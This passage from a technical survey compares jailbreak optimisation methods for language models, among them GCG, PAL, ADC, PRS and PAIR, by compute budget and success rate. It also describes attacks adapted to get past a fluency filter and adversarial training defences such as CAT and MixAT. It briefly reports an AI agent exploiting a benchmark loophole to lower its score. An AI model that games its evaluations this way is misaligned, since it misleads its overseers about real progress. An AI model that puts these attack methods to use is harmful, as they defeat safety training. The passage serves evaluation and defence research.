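| One gradient (forward and backward) | 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 80 | 3.84 × 10¹² |
| GCG's candidates | 500 × 512 × 1.28 × 10¹² | 3.28 × 10¹⁷ |
| GCG's gradients | 500 × 3.84 × 10¹² | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |
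| Nine steps of an embedding attack | 9 × 3.84 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹³ |

GCG needs about $3.3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs in total, and its gradients account for only 0.6 per cent of that.

The nine embedding steps need about 9,500 times less compute than the GCG run. This ratio overstates the embedding attack's advantage because it compares the average number of steps that Schwinn and colleagues needed for an affirmative reply, nine, with GCG's full budget of 500 steps. The embedding attack's full run of 200 steps would take $7.7 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, about 430 times less than the GCG run.

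A program can reduce this computation by storing the model's calculations for the tokens before the suffix, which are the same for every candidate. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* reports $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs for one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B. The simple formula gives $6.6 \times 10^{14}$, and reusing stored calculations probably explains most of the difference. When the study compares models of different sizes, it also divides FLOPs by the number of parameters. Without this adjustment, a fixed number of FLOPs would allow nearly 11 times as many steps on Gemma 3 1B as on Llama 3.1 8B.

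FLOP counts can also mislead. Boreiko and colleagues count every model that helps to find the jailbreak, including attacker models and judges, but they note that a jailbreak copied from a list would count as zero FLOPs. FLOP counts therefore understate the work behind attacks that start from ready-made templates or suffixes. Two attacks with equal FLOPs can also take different amounts of time, since the processor often waits for data from memory when a model writes a reply one token at a time.

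### Why search and sampling need separate accounts

In the example above, fifty replies of 256 tokens to one finished prompt would cost

$$1.28 \times 10^{12} + 50 \times (2 \times 8 \times 10^{9} \times 256) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{14}$$

Generating a reply takes less than a third of the FLOPs of a single GCG step. An evaluator who runs 500 steps and then samples only one reply saves almost no compute and may miss most of the successes. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, moving compute from search to sampling raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points at equal FLOPs. Judging a reply can take more compute than generating it. A judge with 13 billion parameters that reads 500 tokens of instructions, request and reply uses about $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs, three times as many as generation.

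A single total also wouldn't show where the work takes place. Attackers can run GCG's search on their own computers, while Best-of-N sends thousands of messages to the target, whose operator may notice or block them. An attacker who finds a universal suffix can also spread the work of one search over many requests, whereas sampling must be repeated for each one.

### Checklist for a reported ASR

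1. **Requests.** Find the dataset, the subset and the number of requests. For a universal attack, check that the tested requests played no part in the search.
2. **Access.** Check the system prompt and what the attacker could read or change. If the claim concerns a hosted model, the final prompt must survive conversion to text and back.
3. **Baseline.** Look for the success rate of the plain request, and of any handwritten template, with the same number of replies.
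4. **Judge.** Note the model, its instructions and the threshold. Human checks should cover replies from this attack, and the final judge should differ from any judge used in the search.
5. **Replies.** Find out how many replies each prompt received, at what temperature and length, and whether the figure is an average or counts any success.
6. **Prompt.** Establish whether the figure refers to the last prompt, the one with the lowest loss or any prompt from the run.
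7. **Budget.** Look for the steps, candidates and restarts, with search and sampling costs listed separately.
8. **Uncertainty.** Work out the margin of error from the number of requests, and look for repeated runs with different random seeds.

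## How the methods compare under equal budgets

A new attack usually beats GCG in the paper that introduces it, but each paper chooses its own requests, judge and budget. Three studies have each compared attacks under common rules. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods by how far they lower the token-forcing loss on harmful requests. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design attack algorithms, tested 33 published methods on a task with random target strings. Boreiko and colleagues compared the success rates of five complete attacks, with and without a limit on how unusual the prompt may look.

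All three use the usual FLOP estimate, which probably overstates the compute used by the backward pass. This hardly affects GCG but matters more for a hybrid attack that computes one gradient and checks one rounded suffix per step. The estimate counts 8 operations per parameter and token for each step of such an attack, when 6 would be enough, so an accurate count would allow a third more steps within the same budget.

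### Fourteen search methods on harmful requests

Ben-Tov and Sharif gave every method the same target strings, a 20-token suffix that started from random tokens, and at most $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. They tested the methods on four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B) with 15 requests from ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and three random starts per request, for a total of 180 tasks. In each task they ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss reached, and they averaged the ranks across tasks.

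The table gives the approximate mean ranks of four methods. Its third column is an estimate that assumes the program runs the model on every candidate.

| Method | Candidates per step | Steps for the same FLOPs (GCG = 1) | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 128 | 4 | 3 |
| MAC | 256 | 2 | 3.5 |
| GCG | 512 | 1 | 4.5 |
| RAL | 32 | 16 | 5 |

HotFlip, which relies on gradients alone, did significantly worse than every other method. GBDA and PEZ also trailed, as did the beam searches BEAST and AdvDecoding, the second of which takes its tokens from another model. Both searches stop long before they reach the FLOP limit.

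To decide which differences are larger than chance would explain, the researchers used the Nemenyi test. For $K$ methods and $N$ tasks, two mean ranks differ significantly if the gap between them exceeds the critical difference,

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{K(K+1)}{6N}}.$$

For 14 methods at the 5 per cent level, $q$ is 3.354, so the critical difference over 180 tasks is 1.48. PAL's lead over GCG is just large enough to be significant, but MAC's is not. RAL, which uses no gradient, does not differ significantly from GCG either.

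The formula assumes 180 independent tasks, but the three random starts on the same request and model are closely related. If each set of three counted as one task, $N$ would be 60, the critical difference would be 2.56, and PAL's lead over GCG would no longer be significant. HotFlip's last place and the weakness of the early relaxations are safer conclusions than the order of the top methods.

PAL normally takes its gradients from a second model. Here they came from the target, so PAL became a variant of GCG that tries a quarter as many candidates per step. For the same FLOPs, it can therefore change its suffix about four times as often, which may explain most of its lead. A further experiment by Ben-Tov and Sharif fits this explanation, since momentum apparently adds little once the search takes many small steps. They added MAC's momentum to PAL's settings and ranked the result against the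 other 14 methods. The combination had a mean rank of 3.26, compared with 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC, and these differences are well within the new critical difference of 1.60.

The ranking depends somewhat on the budget. The researchers recomputed it using the best suffix each run had found at smaller budgets. The rank correlation with the final ranking, where 1 means the orders are identical, was 0.98 at $10^{17}$ FLOPs and 0.91 at $3 \times 10^{16}$, but only 0.58 at $10^{16}$. PAL came first and HotFlip last at every budget, while the beam searches ranked higher when the budget was small.

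A lower loss also went with more harmful replies. The correlation between the methods' rankings by loss and by StrongREJECT score was 0.90. Methods that lower the loss further tend to succeed more often, but the loss is a poor guide to whether a particular prompt works, and many attacks reach a low loss and still fail.

The same 14 methods finished in nearly the same order as for jailbreaks (correlation 0.94) when the task was to make a planted passage rank highly in a search engine that compares text embeddings. The methods still change real tokens in this task, so these are not embedding attacks in the sense used here. PAL, MAC and GCG led again, with mean ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14.

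Results like these also depend on how well the researchers rebuilt each method. They checked their version of GCG against a widely used implementation, using the same settings on 45 tasks. The average final loss was 0.60 for theirs and 0.63 for the other.

### Thirty-three methods on random targets

A compliant target is somewhat easier to reach when the prompt contains a harmful request, because the target is ordinary English that fits the request. *Claudini* removes this advantage by using targets of 10 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and prompts that contain only a 15-token suffix. It also removes parts of the attacks that serve only to get past safety training, such as handwritten templates and judges. The comparison therefore tests only optimisation, with a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs per run.

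The task is possible in principle, since 15 tokens leave room for an instruction to repeat the target. Three of the five models have 7 billion parameters, while Gemma 2 has 2 billion and Llama 3 has 8 billion. The table gives mean losses on targets not used to develop or tune any method. These losses appear to be averaged per target token. On that scale, Llama 2 would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}000$, or about 10.4, if it gave all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability.

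| Method | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 3.42 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 3.17 | 3.85 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
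| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| PRS | 12.03 | 9.82 | 17.45 | 12.74 | 9.62 | 12.33 |
| BEAST | 12.74 | 11.34 | 17.98 | 14.91 | 10.94 | 13.58 |
| Regularised relaxation | 17.75 | 13.53 | 20.80 | 16.03 | 14.27 | 16.48 |
| GCG, tuned on Qwen | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC, tuned on Qwen | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Agent's version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
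| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

I-GCG-LSGM, the best published method, is GCG with the first of Li and colleagues' two changes. This change weakens the part of the gradient that passes through each module. Using both changes gave a slightly higher average loss, 3.43, and the second change alone gave 4.92, worse than plain GCG. *Claudini* uses the name I-GCG for Li and colleagues' work, while other papers use it for a different GCG variant by Jia and colleagues.

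Even the best of these results, a loss of 3.23, is far from success, since it corresponds to a typical probability of 4 per cent for each target token. GCG's loss of 4.43 corresponds to about 1 per cent. Harmful requests with natural targets are much easier to attack.

The averages for GCG, PGD and ADC are practically equal. PGD was much faster than GCG in Geisler and colleagues' tests, but those tests left open how the two compare when both get the same number of FLOPs. Here neither has a clear advantage, at least on this task. On four of the five models, their losses are within about 0.6 of each other.

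However, equal averages can hide large differences between models. ADC had the lowest loss of the published methods on Gemma 2 2B, but came 15th on Qwen and 17th on Llama 2. An evaluator who tested only one model could conclude that ADC is the best available attack or a mediocre one, depending on the model.

GBDA and PEZ are far behind, as they were in Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking. On Llama 2, both have a higher loss than if the model gave every token equal probability. Regularised relaxation does even worse, although Chacko and colleagues found that it beat GCG on all five models they tested. They counted harmful replies, which a model can give without producing the exact target, and ran GCG for half as long as usual. Rounding to tokens only once, at the end, is probably also a greater handicap when the targets are random.

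The two studies agree less about variants of GCG. MAC beats GCG in both, but GCG++, which comes from the same paper as PAL, had an average loss of 6.83 in *Claudini*, much worse than plain GCG. The benchmark replaced GCG++'s margin loss with the ordinary token-forcing loss, which may account for part of the difference.

### How much tuning changes the order

Most of these methods ran with their published settings. *Claudini* tested how much tuning those settings would help. It used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically, to try 100 combinations for each of 25 methods, always on Qwen.

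Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, and the loss fell on all five models. Tuned GCG performs as well as I-GCG-LSGM does at its published settings. A new method may therefore beat standard GCG because of better settings rather than a better idea. Tuning also lowered MAC's loss from 3.85 to 2.74, and lowered the loss of the version with both of Li and colleagues' changes from 3.43 to 2.51, the lowest of any tuned method.

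ADC is the clearest case of overfitting. Tuning lowered its loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on the other four models, and its average loss rose from 4.47 to 6.03. On Llama 2, the tuned version's loss was slightly higher than if every token had been given equal probability. An evaluator therefore can't assume that ADC settings tuned on one model will work on another. ADC ties the number of tokens allowed at each position to the search's progress, so its settings may have to suit the model more closely than GCG's do.

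An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the two best optimisers, which tied for the lowest average loss, 1.85. The agent started with the code and results of the published methods. In each of about 100 rounds, it wrote a new optimiser, ran it and checked the resulting loss. It worked on Qwen first, then on Llama 2 and finally on Gemma 7B.

The agent's strongest design combines ADC with a milder form of Li and colleagues' first change. ADC runs several searches in parallel and averages their losses, so adding more searches makes each one take smaller steps. The agent's design sums the losses instead, which keeps the step size the same however many searches there are. A second agent, running on Kimi K2.6, independently combined ADC with Li and colleagues' change. The researchers describe both designs as known ideas that were recombined and then heavily tuned. Version 82, for example, is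 the best of 46 variants of one design that differ only in their settings.

The agent's average of 1.85 is therefore more fairly compared with 2.51, the best average among the tuned methods, than with the untuned 3.23. Its advantage also varies by model. The agent's two best versions had a slightly higher loss than untuned GCG on Llama 2, and a higher loss than the original ADC on Gemma 2 2B. More than half of version 82's lead over I-GCG-LSGM comes from Qwen, the model the agent started on. But on Llama 3 8B, which the agent had never worked on, its designs reduced the loss to well under half of the lowest that any published method achieved.

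Another agent, running on GPT-5.5, found a loophole in the benchmark. The suffix is longer than the target, so the agent could start the search with the target already in the suffix. This reduced the loss on new Qwen targets to 0.04. The researchers left this method out of the main comparison because it doesn't improve the search.

The agents' designs also succeeded at a more practical task. Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The researchers placed a suffix in such a document and tried to make the model output a single fixed word. Version 82 succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best tuned method from the literature succeeded in 82 per cent. But the researchers fed the suffixes to the model as token IDs, and the search did not check whether typed text would produce the same IDs, so someone who could only type the suffix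 might succeed less often.

### Five complete attacks under a fluency limit

Boreiko and colleagues tested complete attacks, including any handwritten templates. They ran GCG, PRS, AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR on ten open models, with the same HarmBench requests, judge and safety-oriented system prompt used when GCG scored 36 per cent on Llama 2.

They first ran the attacks without restrictions and then with a fluency limit, which rejects prompts that look too unlike ordinary text. The limit uses counts of neighbouring pairs of words, or more exactly of tokens, in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and code. If $C$ is the number of times something occurs in this collection, the probability of a token $w_n$ after the token $w_{n-1}$ is

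$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}.$$

Adding 1 to every pair's count ensures that no pair has a probability of zero. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes each window's perplexity, which is the geometric mean of $1/P$ over its seven pairs. It rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276.

Suppose all seven pairs in a window have a probability of 1 in 100. The perplexity is then 100. If one of them is a rare surname with a probability of 1 in a million, the perplexity rises only to about 370, and the prompt still passes. If all seven pairs are that rare, as they might be in a suffix of unrelated tokens, the perplexity is a million and the filter rejects the prompt. (These probabilities are invented.)

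The researchers chose the threshold so that 99.9 per cent of windows from ordinary text would pass. About the same share of prompts from a separate collection of everyday instructions also passed. Counting longer sequences of up to six tokens separated attacks from ordinary text less well, because most long sequences are too rare to count reliably.

A language model could judge fluency instead, but the scores would depend on which model was used. The pair counts are the same for every target, and looking them up takes almost no computation. Their main weakness is handling languages other than English. The filter rejected 0.3 per cent of the original English HarmBench requests, but 29 per cent of the German translations and 69 per cent of the Finnish ones.

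With the filter in place, the original PRS attack never succeeded on any of the ten models, and GCG succeeded on at most 3 per cent of requests. These figures cover only attackers who don't know about the filter, so the researchers also adapted all five attacks to take its limit into account. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for the original attacks without the limit and the adapted attacks with it.

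| Attack | Without the limit | Lowest and highest model, without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 46–98 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1–70 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 0–69 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 2–51 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 0–32 | 10 |

The fluency limit lowers the scores of PRS and GCG by a few points but doesn't affect PAIR and BEAST, because these two already produce fairly natural text. The ranking stays the same, so the fluency of PAIR and BEAST doesn't improve their rank in this test.

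The limit had a larger effect on some models. On Llama 2 7B, it reduced PRS's success rate from 82 to 63 per cent. In a smaller test of 50 requests on that model, the median computation per request rose from $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ to $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. A stricter threshold that passed only 95 per cent of ordinary text kept PRS's success rate below about 25 per cent, but rejecting the other 5 per cent would annoy a service's users.

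Boreiko and colleagues are the least strict about budgets of the three studies. They report the FLOPs but don't equalise them, because each attack keeps its own stopping rule. PRS could take up to 100,000 steps, and the judge could check up to ten of its prompts for each request. PAIR stopped after at most 60 drafts and BEAST after 40 tokens. The table therefore compares the attacks roughly as their designers would run them, and PAIR and BEAST might do better with more computation.

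The averages also depend on which models were tested. On Gemma 2 2B, AutoDAN succeeded on 61 per cent of requests and GCG on 32 per cent. On Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN succeeded on 1 per cent and GCG on 36 per cent. Six of the ten models are Llama models, and AutoDAN succeeded on at most 5 per cent of requests on each of them. A test with fewer Llama models could have ranked AutoDAN above GCG.

### Why PRS leads one comparison and trails in another

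PRS has by far the highest success rate in Boreiko and colleagues' test, but it ranks 27th of 33 in *Claudini*. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking, PRS's random search is also behind RAL, which doesn't use gradients either. These results are compatible because "PRS" refers to different things in the three studies.

The complete attack combines a handwritten template, a prepared starting suffix and a random search that makes one token, such as "Sure", more likely. *Claudini* removes the template and the prepared suffix, and requires the search to force ten unrelated tokens instead of one plausible one. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking, the search also starts from random tokens, uses no template and scores the whole target string. Both studies therefore measure only the random search, which is an unremarkable optimiser.

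The template alone can account for much of an attack's success, as Ben-Tov and Sharif's control with exclamation marks showed on Gemma-3-12B. On Llama-2-7B, however, the template failed until Andriushchenko and colleagues added the search. Boreiko and colleagues did not test the template without a search, so it is unclear how much of their 89 per cent came from the template and how much from the search.

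Their weakest result for PRS supports this reading. On Gemma 7B, PRS quickly made the first target token very likely, but the model often refused immediately after writing it, and success fell to 46 per cent. This happened only with the safety-oriented system prompt. A search that forces only one token depends on the template to keep the model complying after that token.

BEAST did poorly in all three studies, and stopping early doesn't fully explain this. *Claudini* reran it until the budget was used up, and its average loss was still 13.58. BEAST draws its tokens from those to which the model assigns high probability, and such tokens are probably of little use for forcing a random target.

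*Claudini* also tested other attacks without essential parts. REINFORCE-GCG normally learns from a judge's scores for whole replies, but here it learned only from the share of target tokens it matched. It ranked near last, but that rank doesn't measure its strength in a real jailbreak. *Claudini* itself warns that a low rank in its benchmark need not mean a weak attack.

The comparisons also differ on hybrid attacks. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that relaxations perform worse than the other methods, but they tested only two early designs, GBDA and PEZ. PGD and ADC, which keep the weights close to real tokens more effectively, are competitive with GCG in *Claudini*, and the best optimisers from the AI agents are derived from ADC. Yet regularised relaxation, from the same year as PGD and ADC, came second to last, so an evaluator should judge each hybrid attack separately.

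For a model with open weights, the evidence favours running more than one kind of search. A GCG variant with fewer candidates per step is a good default, and ADC or PGD may succeed on a model where GCG stalls. To test whether anybody could break the model, the evaluator should also try a strong handwritten template and run a control to measure how much the template achieves by itself.

### Where each family stands

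None of the three studies includes embedding attacks or multi-turn attacks, so there is no common ranking of all the families, and the last two rows of the table rely on separate tests with other models, requests and judges. Ranking the families by loss would be misleading. Embedding attacks can reach a much lower loss because they aren't restricted to real tokens, and most multi-turn attacks don't compute a loss.

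| Family | What the search changes | Access during the search | Typical cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, with gradients (GCG, MAC, PAL) | Real tokens | Gradients | About $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs for a full GCG run on an 8-billion-parameter model | Best mean ranks in Ben-Tov and Sharif; eight lowest losses among published methods in *Claudini* |
| Discrete, from probabilities (RAL, PRS, AutoDAN, BEAST) | Real tokens or text | Token probabilities | Median of $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs for PRS on Llama 2 7B | RAL about level with GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif; PRS with its template far ahead in Boreiko and colleagues |
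| Discrete, from replies (PAIR, Best-of-N) | Text | Replies | A few dozen to 10,000 replies, plus judging | PAIR at 13 per cent in Boreiko and colleagues; Best-of-N tested only in an altered form |
| Hybrid (PGD, ADC, GBDA, PEZ) | Relaxed tokens or embeddings, rounded to real tokens | Gradients, and embeddings as input | Usually one gradient per step, plus checks of rounded suffixes | PGD and ADC level with GCG in *Claudini*; GBDA and PEZ weak there and in Ben-Tov and Sharif |
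| Continuous (embedding attacks) | Embeddings | Gradients, and embeddings as input | About $8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs for 200 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model | High success on many open models, but nobody can type the result; no comparison with other families at equal FLOPs |
| Multi-turn (Crescendo, X-Teaming) | Messages in a conversation | Replies | 10 to 50 calls to the target in the main comparison, plus an attacker model and a judge | Five attacks compared with one another under common limits; no equal-budget test against strong single-turn attacks |

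## Training a model against these attacks

Developers can also use adversarial attacks for defence. In *adversarial training*, an inner search looks for a change to a harmful request that makes the model comply, and an outer update then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses the changed request. The search then starts again on the updated model. If training against one family of attacks also stops another, the two probably exploit related weaknesses.

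### Why GCG is too slow for the inner search

R2D2, which came out with HarmBench, uses GCG as its inner search. A full GCG run takes about 257,000 passes through the network, and R2D2 attacks 32 requests in each of 2,000 updates, so it runs only five GCG steps at a time. Even this is slow by the count in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), which replaces GCG with a ten-step embedding attack in two versions, CAT and CAPO.

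| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one request | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

The paper's headline figure of 299 times fewer passes applies to CAPO, while the figure for CAT is about 708. Part of the reduction comes from making fewer updates. The attack itself takes 128 times fewer passes, or about 86 times less computation if a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

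### Training on perturbed embeddings

CAT's inner search moves the embeddings $e(x)$ of a harmful request so that a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ becomes likely. No token's embedding may move further than $\epsilon$, which is 5 to 7.5 per cent of the average embedding length on the 7-billion-parameter models:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \log P(\hat{y} \mid e(x) + \delta).$$

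The outer update then lowers the loss

$$-\log P(y \mid e(x) + \delta^*) + \log P(\hat{y} \mid e(x) + \delta^*) - \log P(y_u \mid x_u).$$

The first term raises the probability of the safe reply $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The second lowers the probability of the harmful reply. The third preserves usefulness by training the model on ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$, with seven ordinary requests for each harmful one. In practice, the first two terms get half the weight of the third.

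Suppose "Name a fruit" is a forbidden request, and the perturbation gives the refusal a probability of 0.10 and the compliant reply 0.60 (invented numbers). Before weighting, the first two terms add up to 2.30 − 0.51 = 1.79. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.70 and 0.05, they add up to 0.36 − 3.00 = −2.64. The second term has no lower bound. Lowering the compliant reply's probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 would reduce the sum by another 4.6, although the model already refuses.

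Xhonneux and colleagues found that models which pushed this term too far stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore use a cut-off, usually −5, below which further reductions earn almost nothing. (The formula printed in the paper does the opposite and nearly switches the term off above the cut-off, so anyone implementing it should follow the description in the appendix.)

CAPO does not need ordinary requests in its training data. It trains the model to increase the safe reply's log-probability relative to the harmful one's by a fixed margin over the original model. The margin is 2 in most runs, which means the ratio of the safe reply's probability to the harmful one's should grow by a factor of about 7.4. The loss also penalises exceeding the margin.

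The researchers tested the trained models on 40 HarmBench requests. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
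| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 |

GCG became much weaker against every model, although the inner search never used a real adversarial suffix. In a control run on Gemma and Phi-3-mini, CAPO's training without perturbations changed GCG's success by only 2.5 points, or one request, so the perturbations account for the gain. Protection against PAIR's rewritten requests was much less consistent, and an embedding attack without a distance limit still broke every trained model.

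Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation of why protection carries over from embeddings to inputs. For a simplified linear model, they prove an upper limit on the error that an attack on the inputs can cause, and this limit falls as $\epsilon$ grows. But the model solves regression problems instead of writing text, and a falling upper limit doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls.

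### Adding a perturbation to a rephrased request

CAT searches only near the original wording. A rewritten request usually has different tokens and a different length, so no small perturbation of the original can reproduce it. MixAT, the method in *MIXAT*, therefore starts some searches from requests rewritten by PAP, an attack that uses a language model to rephrase requests with 40 persuasion strategies.

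For each batch of training requests, the program uses rephrased versions with probability $\alpha = 0.5$ and the plain ones otherwise. In both cases it then runs CAT's embedding search, with $\epsilon = 0.075$, and updates the model with the same kind of loss. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rephrasings of $x$, the search on a rephrased batch covers

$$\{\, e(x') + \delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

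The paper's main measure is the *at-least-one* success rate, the share of requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeds. If three attacks each succeed on 10 per cent of requests, the combined rate is 10 per cent when they succeed on the same requests and 30 per cent when they succeed on different ones. The average would be 10 per cent in both cases. Like other cumulative rates, however, this one is inflated by the judge's false alarms, because a false alarm on any one attack is enough to count the request as broken.

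The researchers trained versions of Zephyr 7B against different attacks and compared them. The last column also includes plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and TAP, an attack related to PAIR.

| Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAP | PAIR | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 |
| Perturbations (CAT) | 12.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 67.5 |
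| Rephrasings | 55.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 77.5 |
| Perturbations or rephrasings | 10.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Perturbed rephrasings (MixAT) | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Training the model on either suffixes or PAP's rephrasings left it vulnerable to the other. Training on embedding perturbations protected it well against token attacks but only partly against rewritten requests. Combining these kinds of training works much better, apparently because each addresses a different weakness.

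The PAIR column is unreliable for moderately robust models. In three runs against one released CAT model, PAIR's success rate was 42.5, 17.5 and 5 per cent. Against R2D2, it was 7.5 per cent here but 60 per cent in Xhonneux and colleagues' table. The evidence for MixAT's overall advantage is more reliable, because its at-least-one rate stayed between 12.5 and 17.5 per cent over three runs, while the released CAT model's ranged from 40 to 70 per cent.

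The next table covers all six models in the study. Its last three columns give the share of requests answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | At least one, original | CAT | MixAT | XSTest answered, original | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100.0 | 67.5 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 95.0 | 52.5 | 99.2 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
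| Llama 3 8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 94.4 | 73.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100.0 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

The paper's summary gives MixAT's rate as below 20 per cent, but this is true of only four of the six models. The test set had only 40 requests, so small differences mean little. Without GCG, MixAT's rate on Zephyr was 6.7 per cent on 240 requests and zero on the original 40.

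Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Each MixAT update takes longer than a CAT update, but MixAT makes only 300 updates, compared with CAT's 760. CAT trained on MixAT's schedule had an at-least-one rate of 75 per cent, so the shorter schedule doesn't explain MixAT's robustness.

**Perturbing the rephrasings.** A simpler variant, DualAT, perturbs only the plain requests and trains on the rephrasings unchanged. The researchers compared it with MixAT at nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. MixAT had the lower at-least-one rate at eight of them, and averaged 14 per cent compared with DualAT's 38 per cent. This is better evidence than the Zephyr table, which has one row for each method and in which the two differ by three requests.

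**Attacking the current model.** When the program prepared all the attacks in advance, using the original model, the at-least-one rate rose from 15 to 25 per cent on Zephyr and from 25 to 55 per cent on Llama 3. Attacks found before training soon stop reflecting the model's remaining weaknesses.

Adding GCG for a tenth of the training samples, with 100 steps each, reduced the rate to 15 per cent on Llama 3 and 5 per cent on Qwen2.5 14B. It also made training take about eight times as long.

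### Testing with an attack the model has not met

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) tested such models with a new attack called inpainting. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of only continuing it. The attacker supplies the start of a harmful reply, and the diffusion model writes prompts that could plausibly precede it. The table gives success rates (in per cent) on Llama 3 8B for 100 JailbreakBench requests.

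| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT, modified | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Inpainted prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Inpainted prompts, perturbed (DAT) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

The model trained using MixAT with GCG appears highly resistant to every attack except the last, which had a success rate of 77 per cent. That figure may be too high, because the study sampled several replies per attack and used StrongREJECT, a judge of uncertain precision. But the same judge found very few successes for the other attacks on this model, so the difference is probably real. The last attack's success rate on Qwen2.5 14B was 75 per cent.

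The fourth row shows the same pattern as before. Training on natural text alone left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N's scrambled letters, and adding perturbations fixed that. DAT's low rate should be read with caution because DAT trains on the same kind of inpainted prompts that the test used.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, tested DAT on less familiar attacks. On Llama 3 8B, DAT cut the average StrongREJECT score from 10.0 to 4.1 out of 100 for translated requests, but only from 22.3 to 19.0 for requests disguised as programming tasks. Their own method, which perturbs a hidden layer in many different directions, cut the score for disguised requests to 8.3. They attribute this to the variety of behaviours that the perturbations provoke during training.

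### When robustness is only refusal

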